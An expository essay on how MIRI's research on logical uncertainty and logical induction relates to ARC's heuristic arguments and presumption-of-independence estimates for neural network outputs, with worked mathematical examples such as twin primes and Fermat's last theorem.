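# From logical uncertainty to heuristic arguments about neural networks: what was inherited and what was not

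## What are logical uncertainty and heuristic arguments?

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about a claim that logic or computation settles but the reasoner has not worked out. For example, someone may be unsure whether a huge number is prime or, before a program has finished running, what it will print. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) studied such uncertainty as part of agent foundations, the mathematics of ideal or bounded reasoners and decision makers. Heuristic arguments, in the sense the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has used since 2022, are deductions that treat quantities as unrelated until somebody finds a reason to think otherwise. They produce estimates that later arguments can overturn. ARC's researchers hope to use them to explain and predict the behaviour of neural networks. Both groups wanted best guesses about things that have exact answers,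 which raises the question of how much ARC took from MIRI's work.

### A digit nobody has computed

*Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) starts with the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi, which nobody has the computing power to find. Most people, if pressed, would give each of the ten possible digits a probability of about 1/10. This is slightly odd because arithmetic determines the digit, so nine of the ten possibilities are false. Mathematicians also have not proved that the digits of pi appear equally often in the long run, and even a proof would not make this digit random.

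The guess of 1/10 is still sensible, as a betting example shows. Suppose someone pays 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the digit is a 7, and keeps paying that price for tickets on later digits. As long as about one digit in ten is a 7, the seller steadily makes money. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the underlying rule, which is that a reasoner who knows nothing relevant to a claim should judge its probability by how often similar claims are true. The paper traces this rule to the statistician Leonard Savage in 1967. It also acknowledges that the rule is difficult to state formally, and the word "similar" is surely part of the difficulty. For example, a large number N has roughly a 1/ln N chance of being prime if we know only its size, but no chance if we also know that its last digit is even.

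That revision required no new observation of the world, which is what separates logical from empirical uncertainty. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a computer whose program is known but whose output is not. If the output depends on an unseen coin toss, thinking can't reveal it, but if the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even, the answer can be worked out by calculation alone.

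### Why ordinary probability theory has no room for 1/10

Yuan lists three conditions that make an assignment of probabilities to statements coherent:

- A trivially true statement, written ⊤, has P(⊤) = 1.
- Equivalent statements have equal probabilities.
- For any two statements, P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B).

If the axioms of arithmetic are taken as certain, these conditions rule out a probability of 1/10 for any value of the distant digit. A very long but finite calculation settles the digit, so exactly one of the ten statements "the digit is 0", "the digit is 1" and so on is a theorem. Given the axioms, a theorem is equivalent to ⊤, so its probability is 1. Substituting ⊤ for A in the third condition gives P(B) + P(not B) = 1, so the other nine statements, whose negations are theorems, each have probability 0.

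Garrabrant and colleagues give a shorter argument for the same conclusion. If the digit is in fact a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies "the digit is a 7", because in logic any statement implies a true one. Coherence requires that P(A) be no greater than P(B) whenever A implies B, so a coherent reasoner must be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2.

Philosophers call this property logical omniscience, because the reasoner knows every consequence of what it believes. Yuan credits the logician Haim Gaifman with a theorem that a coherent assignment amounts to a probability distribution over the models of a theory, meaning the structures in which its axioms hold. A coherent reasoner can still be uncertain about statements that are true in some models and false in others, such as the statement that the axioms of arithmetic are consistent. It can't be uncertain about the digits of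 pi, because they are the same in every model.

The standard defence of coherence fails for a reasoner with limited time, even if coherence is only an ideal that nobody is expected to meet. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti defended the axioms with Dutch books, which are sets of bets that lose money however things turn out. A coherent reasoner never accepts one. But the philosopher Ellery Eells noted in 1990 that a bookmaker can run a Dutch book on de Finetti's terms just by knowing one logical fact that the reasoner does not. I. J. Good had recognised the conflict between coherence and limited reasoning by 1950, and several later writers proposed letting a reasoner ignore an implication until someone proves it. This removes the contradiction but leaves the probability unconstrained, so 9/10 for the digit would be as acceptable as 1/10. MIRI's eventual answer, logical induction, requires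 only that no efficiently computable betting strategy can make unlimited money from the reasoner at limited risk.

### Why agent foundations researchers wanted a theory

MIRI's interest came from a worry about machines more capable than people. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, describe a box containing a Rube Goldberg machine that drops a ball into one of two chutes. A reasoner may know exactly which machine is in the box and still not know which chute the ball will come out of. They thought almost all practical reasoning was like this, including reasoning about what a plan will lead to or what a piece of software will do.

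The problem is most acute when an agent reasons about its own program. A deterministic agent will take exactly one action, but to choose well it has to consider what would happen if it took each of the others. The statement "my program outputs B" is a false statement about a computation for every action B except the one the agent takes. The same difficulty arises if an agent plays a one-off prisoner's dilemma against a perfect copy of itself. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Standard causal reasoning holds the copy's move fixed and recommends defection, although the copy will do whatever the agent does. Soares and Fallenstein ask whether this link also holds for a program that does the same thing in another programming language, or one that matches the agent's choice 98% of the time. They cite work by Mihály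 Bárász and colleagues in which agents read each other's source code and act on what they can prove about it. Some of these agents cooperate reliably without becoming exploitable. Agents that could prove nothing useful about each other's code would need probabilities instead.

Self-improvement raises the same difficulty. An agent that designs a smarter successor cannot check the design by working out everything the successor will do, because if it could, the successor would not be smarter.

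The kind of theory Soares and Fallenstein wanted matters for any comparison with ARC. Their model was Claude Shannon's 1950 account of chess in terms of trees of moves and backtracking. Shannon described a procedure too slow for any machine to carry out in full, but it gave programmers the concepts they needed to explain why a practical shortcut should work. By that standard, an algorithm too slow to use could count as progress, and Garrabrant and colleagues do call theirs impractical. Soares and Fallenstein were less sure about their choice to study uncertainty about sentences of formal logic. They call it a useful starting point but concede that it isn't clear how much of a realistic agent's reasoning it captures.

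### A neural network as a known computation

A trained neural network is also a computation that people can write down completely and still fail to predict. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) study one of the simplest kinds, the multilayer perceptron, in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. A multilayer perceptron multiplies a list of input numbers by a matrix of weights, applies a simple function to each entry of the result (for instance, replacing negative numbers with zero), and repeats with another matrix. A network with 256 inputs, four hidden layers of 256 entries each, and 256 outputs has five matrices containing 327,680 weights in total, which completely specify the function it computes.

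Unlike a distant digit of pi, a network's output on a single given input is easy to compute. People cannot derive the network's overall behaviour, such as its average output across all the inputs it might meet or the share of those inputs on which it does something harmful. Once someone fixes the weights and specifies how inputs arise, the average has an exact value, but computing that value is typically intractable. Wu and colleagues work with random weights, whereas a deployed network has trained ones, but the question has the same logical status in both cases.

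The second condition, a specified source of inputs, does matter. Wu and colleagues have in mind settings such as board games, formal mathematics and simulated physical environments, where people can define the inputs formally. Nobody has such a definition for what the public will type into a chatbot. Uncertainty about how a chatbot will behave next month is therefore partly logical and partly due to ignorance of the world.

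### Averages, correlations and samples

The expectation of a quantity X, written E[X], is the average of its possible values, weighted by their probabilities. If X is always 0 or 1, its expectation is the probability that it is 1.

Two quantities X and Y are correlated when the average of their product, E[XY], differs from the product of their averages. Let X and Y each equal 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. If they are independent, both equal 1 a quarter of the time, so E[XY] is 1/4. If they always agree, E[XY] is 1/2, and if they always disagree, it is 0. The separate averages are 1/2 in all three cases, so they don't determine E[XY]. Averages alone are therefore not enough to estimate the result of a long computation, and a default guess about how X and Y are related is useful.

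Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, take E[X]E[Y] as the default estimate of E[XY]. In their circuit example, a circuit outputs 1 only when k intermediate values all equal 1. If each value equals 1 half the time and no one can see any connection among them, the natural estimate for the output is 2⁻ᵏ. If someone then proves that two of the values are almost always equal, the estimate should double.

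The usual way to estimate such a number is random sampling, or the Monte Carlo method, which draws N inputs at random, runs the computation on each, and averages the results. The typical error shrinks as 1/√N, so ten times the accuracy requires a hundred times as many runs. Machine learning depends on sampling at nearly every stage. Developers choose weights that do well on a sample of training examples, then test them on another sample held back from training.

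Sampling works whether or not anyone understands the computation. Christiano and colleagues concede that a thousand random inputs that all produce a 1 are better evidence than a heuristic argument for the same conclusion, because no overlooked consideration can undermine them. But they object that sampling handles rare events poorly. Distinguishing a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹² would take about 2²⁵⁶ samples, and a failure that occurs once in a billion runs has a 99.9% chance of never appearing in a million tests. It is also impossible to sample from situations that have not yet arisen.

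Christiano and colleagues also object that sampling does not explain why a result holds. An engineer could scramble a circuit beyond recognition while keeping its outputs the same, and sampling would give the same estimate. A short proof, or a good heuristic argument, would have to use the circuit's structure. This objection seems plausible but unfinished, since the distinction between the two kinds of estimate remains an intuition that Christiano and colleagues say they cannot formalise. ARC still built much of its programme on it. ARC has described its research as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings, with formal verification, the use of proofs to check programs.

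There are two ways to arrive at a probability of 1/10 that an unknown digit of pi is a seven. One is to count the sevens among the digits already computed and extrapolate. The other is to argue that nothing in the definition of pi seems to favour any digit.

### From 2012 to 2026

Abram Demski proposed a way of assigning starting probabilities to logical sentences in 2012. Marcus Hutter and colleagues published another in 2013, but Demski and Will Sawin showed that no algorithm could approximate it. Paul Christiano made his own proposal in 2014, and logical induction followed in 2016. Christiano and his colleagues at ARC published their paper on the presumption of independence in 2022, and ARC published *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* in 2024. During 2025 ARC turned to a more concrete goal, which its *Competing with sampling* describes as outperforming random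 sampling at understanding what networks output. Wu and colleagues published their results on random networks in May 2026, and ARC has since invited the public to improve on its algorithms in a contest.

### Inheritance, shared problems and reinvention

Direct inheritance means that later authors took over a definition, theorem or method from earlier work. Dates alone do not show that one piece of work led to another. In a clear example within ARC, Wu and colleagues use cumulant propagation, a way of passing averages and correlations through a computation step by step, and credit it to an appendix of the 2022 paper. Garrabrant and colleagues likewise credit their notion of coherence to Gaifman and their framework to Demski.

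When later authors share a problem with earlier ones, they take up the same question and give a new answer. This is roughly what Garrabrant and colleagues did with the work of the philosopher Ian Hacking, who in 1967 looked for weaker versions of coherence and of the Dutch book condition. They call their approach similar to his in spirit but his methods unsatisfactory.

Independent reinvention means that two groups came up with the same idea and neither learned it from the other. It is the hardest relation to document. Garrabrant and colleagues write that their use of market prices as beliefs closely resembles earlier work by Alina Beygelzimer, John Langford and David Pennock. That wording alone doesn't show whether Garrabrant's group learned the idea from the earlier work or noticed the resemblance afterwards.

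Citations are the easiest evidence of inheritance to collect, but it is probably also easy to read too much into them. A citation inside a definition or a proof suggests inheritance. One in a survey of related work may show only that the authors knew of the earlier paper, and a missing citation proves little, since researchers also pick up ideas in conversation. Shared authorship is evidence too. Christiano wrote one of the 2014 proposals and is first author of the 2022 paper, so ignorance of the earlier field can't explain anything in the later paper. But a researcher can continue working on a question at a new institution without using the old methods.

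The more unusual the formal content two theories share, the stronger the evidence that one inherited it from the other. If both require the expectation of a sum to equal the sum of the expectations, they may each have taken that rule from standard probability theory. An unusual definition that appears in both would be much harder to explain that way.

One way to test whether the later work would have been possible without the earlier is to remove an earlier result and see which later definitions or proofs fail. Without cumulant propagation, Wu and colleagues would lose the core of their algorithms, although these also have another source: the special case that tracks only averages and pairwise correlations is a formula that Wright and colleagues published in 2024. The test works less well when earlier researchers influenced which questions others thought worth asking, because removing a motivation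 doesn't invalidate a proof.

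## What had logical uncertainty research achieved by 2016?

By the end of 2016, researchers at MIRI had an algorithm that gives every sentence of arithmetic a probability and revises those probabilities as it runs. If the distant digits of pi are as hard to predict as they look, the probability it gives to "this digit is a 7" approaches 1/10. The algorithm is far too slow to use. Earlier proposals had each achieved part of this result, usually by giving up something else.

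### Priors over sentences

Someone who sees one black raven after another should grow more confident that all ravens are black. In *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012) looked for a prior, an assignment of probabilities before any evidence, that would make it possible to learn general laws in this way. They relied on two conditions. Gaifman's condition requires the probability that everything has some property to equal the limit, as n grows, of the probability that the first n things all have it. The Cournot condition requires sentences that could be true to have positive probability.

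Bayes' rule shows why both conditions matter. A law implies its instances, so its probability after n confirmed instances is P(law) divided by P(first n instances). If the law starts at 0.1 and the first n instances have a joint probability of 0.125, the law rises to 0.8. Gaifman's condition makes the denominator fall towards the numerator as n grows, so the ratio approaches 1. The Cournot condition keeps the numerator above zero, since a law that started at zero would stay there whatever the evidence.

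Hutter and colleagues proved that such priors exist, but only with a weakened Cournot condition. The strong version, which covers every sentence that is true in at least one model, contradicts Gaifman's condition. In arithmetic, for example, if the axioms are consistent, then they prove, for each number n, that n does not encode a proof of a contradiction. Gaifman's condition then forces "the axioms are consistent" to have probability 1 and its negation to have probability 0, even though the negation is true in some models of the axioms.

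Gaifman's condition also makes these priors impossible to compute, even in the limit. It pushes true generalisations about numbers to probability 1, then true statements built from those generalisations, and so on, until the probabilities coincide with arithmetical truth, which no algorithm can converge on. Sawin and Demski identified this defect and, as Garrabrant and colleagues report in *Logical Induction*, found that Gaifman's condition conflicts with computability even under a very weak coherence requirement, as long as the prior also avoids extreme probabilities for unsettled sentences. A computable theory therefore has to drop one of these requirements, and the later ones dropped Gaifman's condition.

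Demski's 2012 paper, *Logical Prior Probability*, took this route. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, describe a modified version of his method, which builds a complete theory at random:

1. Start with the axioms.
2. Generate a random program by tossing coins, so that short programs are likelier than long ones, and read its output as a list of sentences.
3. Add the list to the theory if the result is consistent. Otherwise throw the list away.
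4. Repeat forever.

The probability of a sentence is the chance that it ends up in the theory. These probabilities are coherent because every finished theory is consistent and contains each sentence or its negation. Only sentences that can be disproved have probability zero. Any other sentence that a 50-bit program can print, for example, has at least a 2⁻⁵⁰ chance of going in first. No algorithm can carry out step 3 exactly, because consistency is undecidable. But a computer can look for contradictions with short proofs, then longer ones, and its estimates converge on the right values.

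### Relaxing coherence

Hutter's and Demski's priors describe what a reasoner would believe after thinking forever. Gaifman had considered reasoners with less time in his 2004 paper, *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements*. He proposed requiring coherence only within a limited set of sentences, and only as far as the reasoner can deduce. These rules allow a probability of 1/10 for the distant digit of pi, but they also allow other values.

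Christiano's 2014 report, *Non-Omniscience, Probabilistic Inference, and Metamathematics*, aimed for an algorithm that a computer could run. According to its abstract, reproduced in MIRI's *New report*, the main technical difficulty is relaxing logical consistency enough for a bounded reasoner while preserving useful inferences and correct updating on evidence. Full coherence takes a lot of computation to check even in simple cases. Twenty sentences have over a million joint assignments of true and false, and a coherent reasoner has to know which of them are contradictory. Garrabrant and colleagues count the report among the proposals in which an implication has no effect until someone proves it. For example, if A implies B, a P(A) of 0.7 and a P(B) of 0.4 are acceptable until the implication is proved, and then at least one of them must change.

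Christiano also treated mathematical theories as hidden structure behind physical observations. For example, seeing a reliable computer report that a number is prime is evidence about arithmetic as well as a physical observation. A reasoner with a single probability assignment over physical and mathematical sentences can update on that report as it would on any other evidence.

The report had some influence inside MIRI. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues took their definition of logical uncertainty from it in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test* (2016). They also grouped the report's method with Demski's, as approaches that enforce more of the probability axioms as computing power grows, and objected that this only weakly constrains a reasoner's guesses at any finite time.

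*Inductive Coherence* raises a serious objection to judging a method only by whether it is coherent in the limit. A method could give a claim about a program's output any probability until it had run the program, then switch to 0 or 1. Every sentence would end up with the right value, so the method would be coherent in the limit. But it would never have produced a sensible guess about a computation too long to run, even though the research was meant to produce such guesses.

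### Two subproblems

MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* separated two things a good guesser should do before an answer is available. The first is to respect logical relations between claims. For instance, the probabilities of "this program outputs an odd number" and "this program outputs an even number" should sum to at most 1. The second is to notice how often claims of a given kind are true and use that frequency as a probability.

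Inductive coherence is a formal version of respecting logical relations. Its central move is to consider endless sequences of sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, where a program can write down the nth sentence in a time that grows only polynomially with n. Proving the sentences may take vastly longer. Write Mₙ(φ) for the probability that a method gives φ in its nth round. The method is inductively coherent if:

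- Mₙ(⊥) approaches 0, where ⊥ is a contradiction.
- Mₙ(φₙ) converges whenever each sentence in the sequence provably implies the next.
- Mₙ(φₙ) + Mₙ(ψₙ) + Mₙ(χₙ) approaches 1 whenever it is provable, for every n, that exactly one of the three sentences is true.

These modest-looking conditions have strong consequences. Suppose φₙ and ψₙ are provably equivalent for every n. Then exactly one of φₙ, not-φₙ and ⊥ is true, and exactly one of ψₙ, not-φₙ and ⊥ is true. The probabilities in each triple therefore have a sum that approaches 1, and subtracting one sum from the other shows that Mₙ(φₙ) − Mₙ(ψₙ) approaches 0. This convergence happens by round n even if the shortest proof of equivalence is astronomically long, but a single round may take exponential time or worse.

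The random-theory method meets all three conditions. By round n it has drawn 2ⁿ random programs, and a program that prints the relevant sequence is almost certain to be among them once n is large. But the method does not assign probability 1/10 to a digit of pi having a particular value. Garrabrant and colleagues say they have no reason to expect an inductively coherent method to do so. The probabilities come from the length of the programs that print a sentence, and the procedure does not count how often sentences of that type have turned out true.

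### The Benford test

Learning from frequencies needed a different test, based on Benford's law. Under this law, which holds for many collections of numbers, the first digit is d with frequency log₁₀(1 + 1/d), or about 0.301 for d = 1. Powers of 3 provably follow the law. Six of the first twenty, from 3 to 3,486,784,401, begin with a 1.

Garrabrant and colleagues apply this to numbers in Donald Knuth's arrow notation, where 3 ↑ 3 is 3³, or 27, and 3 ↑↑ 3 is 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion. The next number, 3 ↑↑↑ 3, is a tower of about 7.6 trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below. It is still a power of 3, but probably nobody will ever know its first digit, so the reasonable probability that it begins with a 1 seems to be log₁₀ 2. If ↑ⁿ stands for n arrows, a method passes the Benford test when the probability it gives to "3 ↑ⁿ 3 begins with a 1" approaches log₁₀ 2 as n grows.

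A programmer could pass the test by typing in 0.301, so the paper also defines a general version. The frequency alone doesn't justify the guess, because a quick program might be able to pick out a subset with a larger share of true sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues call a set of sentences an irreducible pattern with probability p if every program W that selects sentences from it within the time limit picks true ones at a rate close to p. Specifically, the share of true sentences among the first m selected must lie within c·K(W)·√(log log m)/√m of p, where K(W) is the length of W in bits and c is a constant. A sequence of independent coin tosses with bias p would almost surely satisfy this bound. The sentences about 3 ↑ⁿ 3 are only conjectured to satisfy it.

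Their algorithm estimates the probability of a sentence by searching for a reference class. It tries short programs that define a class containing the sentence, and uses other short programs to look for subclasses where the frequency of true sentences is noticeably different. It then chooses the probability best supported by a simple class that survives these checks. This is a fair way to formalise "how often are similar claims true?", where claims are similar if they belong to a class with a short definition and no predictable exceptions. For sentences in an irreducible pattern with probability p, the algorithm's estimates converge to p. The researchers acknowledge that the algorithm is too slow to use in practice, and that they did not try to make its estimates satisfy the probability axioms in the limit.

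A later MIRI paper, *Asymptotic convergence in online learning with unbounded delays*, addressed the problem that answers may arrive very late. Suppose that sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and that a single unpredictable digit of pi decides the truth of each block. The right probability for every sentence is 1/2. But if a block of a billion turns out true, a forecaster who said 1/2 will score much worse than one who guessed 1. The paper's algorithm therefore scores forecasters only on sparse selections of their predictions, chosen so that the results are independent.

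Nobody knew how to combine these solutions. According to MIRI, the methods that solved one subproblem didn't appear to help with the other. The frequency method looks up each sentence separately, so it may place three mutually exclusive claims in three unrelated classes and give them probabilities that sum to 1.2. Rescaling those probabilities could then stop them from matching the frequencies. The random-theory method gets the sum right because each theory it builds is consistent, but its probabilities depend on simplicity, so it would presumably need to be rebuilt around frequencies to assign the right probabilities to the digits of pi.

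### Logical induction

Logical induction solved both subproblems with a single requirement, borrowed from the Dutch book tradition. Its setting has four ingredients.

A **deductive process** is a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences, D₁, D₂, D₃ and so on, in which each set contains the one before it. For example, Dₙ could contain every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. Garrabrant and colleagues compare a deductive process to a community of mathematicians who add machine-checked proofs to a database.

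On day n the reasoner publishes a price Pₙ(φ) between $0 and $1 for each sentence φ, which serves as its probability that φ is true. The reasoner has to buy and sell shares in φ at that price. A share is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false.

**Traders** bet against these prices. On day n, a trader produces, in time polynomial in n, a strategy that sets how many shares of which sentences to buy or sell. The amounts may depend on all prices so far, including that day's, but they must vary continuously with those prices, so a tiny change in price can't turn a large purchase into a large sale.

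**Plausible worlds** determine what a trader's holdings might be worth. A plausible world on day n assigns true or false to every sentence, makes everything in Dₙ true, and obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not". It may contain contradictions that nobody has yet exposed, such as a digit of pi that is both a 3 and a 7.

An example from *Logical Induction* shows how these fit together. Let A and B be two sentences priced at 20 and 30 cents. A trader buys ten shares of each and pays $2 + $3 = $5. Before the deductive process has produced anything relevant, four combinations are plausible:

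| A | B | Value of shares | Net worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | $20 | +$15 |
| true | false | $10 | +$5 |
| false | true | $10 | +$5 |
| false | false | $0 | −$5 |

Then "A or B" appears in the deductive process. The bottom row is no longer plausible, so the trader is ahead by at least $5 in every remaining world, even if neither A nor B is provable. If the prices stay the same and the trader makes the same purchase every day, its guaranteed profit grows by $5 a day without limit.

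A trader exploits the market if its net worth, taken over all days and all worlds plausible on those days, has a limit on losses but no limit on gains. A market is a logical inductor if no trader with a polynomial-time strategy exploits it. This definition avoids Eells's objection to the classical Dutch book because a reasoner who doesn't know a single fact can lose only a finite amount from it, and the definition rules out only weaknesses that a trader can go on using forever.

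### How the algorithm sets its prices

The algorithm has to choose today's prices even though the traders' orders depend on them. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate the danger of this circularity with a sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. If traders could buy at any price below 50 cents and sell at any price from 50 cents up, they would trade at every price. Requiring orders to change continuously with price removes the problem, because a trader that buys at one price and sells at another must then do neither at some price in between.

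With many sentences, the algorithm needs the same fact in more dimensions. Any list of prices can be adjusted by raising the price of whatever a trader would buy and lowering the price of whatever it would sell, keeping every price between $0 and $1. Because the trader's strategy is continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves at least one list of prices unchanged. At those prices, if the trader trades at all, it only buys sentences that cost $1 and only sells sentences that cost $0. It can't profit from either, whatever turns out to be true. A computer can search for prices close enough to the fixed point that the trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, and so at most $1 in total.

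That handles one trader, but there are infinitely many. The algorithm therefore combines them into a single large trader, including more of them each day, and sets prices against it. Adding up their orders unchanged would fail, because one trader's unlimited losses could cancel another's unlimited gains. So the algorithm gives each trader a budget of b dollars and scales down any order that could push its losses beyond b in a plausible world. Trader number k takes part once for every whole-number budget b, with its orders multiplied by 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ. Together, all these copies can lose at most $2.

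If some trader exploited the market, its losses would be limited, so some budget would be large enough never to restrict it. The copy with that budget would have unlimited gains even after scaling, and the other copies could lose at most $2 in total, so the combined trader's gains would be unlimited too. But the prices limit those gains to $1. Therefore no trader on the list exploits the market, and a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. The calculation uses proved theorems only in the budgets, to determine which worlds are still plausible.

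### What the criterion guarantees

Garrabrant and colleagues list seventeen properties that writers on the subject have wanted from a logically uncertain reasoner. They designed their algorithm to satisfy only two of these, computability and resistance to exploitation, and then proved that it satisfies ten more. Most of the proofs describe a trader that would get rich if the property failed.

The price of every sentence converges, because otherwise a trader could keep buying low and selling high forever. The limiting prices, written P∞, are coherent, meaning that they obey the probability axioms and equal 1 for every theorem and 0 for every refutable sentence. Demski's method was also coherent in the limit, so this property was not the main advance.

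Timely learning means that if a program can efficiently write down a sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, then Pₙ(φₙ) approaches 1, however long the proofs are. For example, a slow program might always output 0, 1 or 2, although no general proof of this exists. Running the program would still prove each statement φₙ, "on input n the output is 0, 1 or 2". If the price of φₙ kept dropping below 0.9, a trader could buy a share, wait for the proof, collect at least 10 cents and start again, never risking more than a dollar. So the prices have to rise by about day n, even if the program takes a million years to finish on that input. The same reasoning covers relations between sentences. If exactly three of every seven sentences are true and nobody can tell which, the seven prices eventually sum to about 3. Inductive coherence follows as a special case.

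The theorem on pseudorandom frequencies concerns a sequence of sentences that can each be proved or disproved. If their overall frequency of truth is p, and no efficient method, even one that uses the market's own prices, can pick out an infinite selection with a different frequency, then Pₙ(φₙ) approaches p. The limit is 1/10 for suitably distant digits of pi and log₁₀ 2 for the Benford sentences, though both results assume that the digits are unpredictable, which is unproved. An extended version of the theorem handles the blocks of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 sentences. The result about relations also holds, so one set of prices has both properties that MIRI had been unable to combine.

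**Non-dogmatism.** If the axioms do not refute φ, then P∞(φ) is above 0, and if they do not prove φ, it is below 1. Suppose a trader with $1 spends 50 cents on a share of φ once the price falls below 50 cents, 25 cents on another once it falls below 25, and so on. If the price went to zero, the trader would own unlimited shares for a total of $1, and a world in which they all paid out would remain plausible forever. Non-dogmatism also rules out Gaifman's condition. A logical inductor over arithmetic comes to expect, for ever larger n, that no proof of n characters or fewer reaches a contradiction, but the probability it gives to the consistency of arithmetic stays below 1 even in the limit.

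**Self-trust.** A logical inductor can assign probabilities to statements about its own future prices, because those prices are also outputs of a computation. Today's price for φₙ comes to match today's expectation of its price on a specified later day, so the inductor doesn't expect to change its mind in a particular direction. It also comes to defer to its later prices, in that its current probability for φₙ, conditional on the later price being above 0.8, is at least about 0.8. Gödel and others had shown that formal proof systems can't have strong forms of this self-trust. Even a probabilistic form was attractive because of Soares and Fallenstein's worry about agents that design their own successors.

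### What it does not provide

All these guarantees concern the long run. "Pₙ(φₙ) approaches 1/10" means that for any margin of error, there is some day after which the price stays within it, and the theorems place no useful limit on when that day comes. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if someone takes a logical inductor and sets every price to zero on day 23, the result is still a logical inductor. The same holds for any finite number of days, including the first trillion. So the criterion doesn't require a good probability for any particular sentence on any particular day. Non-dogmatism, too, applies only to the limiting prices.

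The algorithm is also impractically slow, since each day it has to search for prices that satisfy a growing number of traders across a huge number of plausible worlds. Restricting traders to faster strategies, such as those that take at most about n² steps, would speed it up but make the prices worse, because fewer patterns would count as exploitable. The algorithm also doesn't prioritize some sentences over others, and a user can't make it focus on a particular one.

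The most important gap for a comparison with ARC is probably that the algorithm takes only a deductive process as input. A mathematician who has a good but unproved argument that some number is probably prime cannot submit it. The argument can affect the price only if a trader on the list happens to bet in line with it, and then only in proportion to that trader's weight and remaining budget. A price of 0.1, for example, comes with no record of the considerations that produced it. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) concede that their algorithm's update mechanism is "not very transparent" and leave open whether a more principled account of the individual steps is possible.

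## How does the presumption of independence turn an argument into an estimate?

Christiano and colleagues wanted a program that would take unproved arguments as its main input, unlike a logical inductor. They started from estimates that number theorists, including Terence Tao, had long made about questions nobody could settle by proof.

### Twin primes

Twin primes are primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many pairs, but we can easily estimate how many there are below a large number N. By the prime number theorem, a random whole number x up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, and so is x + 2. The probability that both are prime is harder to find, so under the presumption of independence we multiply the two probabilities by default. The product is 1/ln²N, which predicts about N/ln²N pairs. This number grows without limit as N increases,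 so if the pairs are also independent of one another, there are infinitely many with probability 1.

The prediction can be off by chance. Near 10,000, for example, the formula gives each x a probability of about 1/100, so the range from 10,000 to 10,100 should contain about one pair. It contains four, starting at 10,007, 10,037, 10,067 and 10,091.

It can also be off because x and x + 2 are related. Both are odd half the time, but if their divisibility by 2 were independent, this would happen only a quarter of the time, so the estimate should double. Neither is a multiple of 3 only when x leaves a remainder of 2 on division by 3, which happens a third of the time. Independence would give (2/3)² = 4/9, so the estimate should be multiplied by 3/4. The factor is 15/16 for 5 and 35/36 for 7, and the product over all primes is about 1.32, which puts the corrected estimate about 30% above N/ln²N.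 Christiano and colleagues report that it seems to match the data, although a proof looks extremely difficult.

The same reasoning fails completely for x and x + 1. It again predicts about N/ln²N pairs of primes, and infinitely many with probability 1. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only pair. The correction factor for divisibility by 2 is therefore zero here.

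An estimate of probability 1 was therefore wrong, and the error wasn't due to chance. Christiano and colleagues say that these probabilities measure only the uncertainty due to chance. They don't include the possibility that someone will notice a relationship everyone had missed, a possibility the paper calls defeasibility. This makes them hard to use as betting odds, because a probability of 1 would normally mean that no argument could change the estimate.

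The method also applies beyond primes. SHA-256 is a standard scrambling function that turns an input into 256 bits. Suppose its output bits behave like independent coin tosses and different inputs give unrelated outputs. Then the chance that at least one of the 2²⁵⁶ possible 256-bit inputs produces all zeros is about 1 − 1/e, or 63%. Christiano and colleagues also sampled the 105 pages in Wikipedia's category of unsolved problems in number theory, and estimated that they could find a convincing argument of this kind for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warn against taking that figure too seriously, since they were judging their own arguments without a formal standard.

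An example with pool balls shows how an estimate can be good for one purpose and bad for another. Fifteen frictionless balls start in the left half of a table and move in random directions. Describing them all takes 60 numbers, but if different balls are independent, it is enough to track the four numbers that give a typical ball's position and velocity. The calculation predicts that within 20 seconds each ball is almost equally likely to be in either half, and that the remaining bias towards the left shrinks exponentially. However, the balls might all be moving almost parallel to the dividing line, in which case they can stay on the left without ever colliding. The probability of this falls only as 1/t¹⁵, where t is the time, so it eventually accounts for most of the bias. The independence assumption misses it because it treats each pair of balls as having a new chance to collide at every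 moment.

### Revising an estimate: Fermat's last theorem

Fermat's last theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s, so we can compare the heuristic estimates with the truth.

Let a be the larger of the two numbers on the left. Then cⁿ lies between aⁿ and 2aⁿ, a range that contains aⁿ whole numbers. Of these, a have the form aⁿ + bⁿ, and about (2^(1/n) − 1)·a are nth powers. If the two properties are independent, the expected number of matches is the product of these counts divided by aⁿ. For n = 4 and a = 6, for instance, the range contains 1,296 numbers, six of which are sums of the right form and one of which is a fourth power, so the expected number of matches is 6/1,296, or about 0.5%. Combining all values of a gives a 2.8% chance that a solution exists for n = 4. Christiano and colleagues then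 revise this figure several times:

- The only fourth power in the range for a = 6 is 7⁴ = 2,401. Subtracting 6⁴ leaves 1,105, which is not a fourth power. Ruling out this case lowers the estimate to 2.3%.
- If a and b have a common factor, dividing it out gives a smaller solution. It is therefore enough to look for solutions without one, which removes about 39% of the remaining chances and lowers the estimate to 1.4%.
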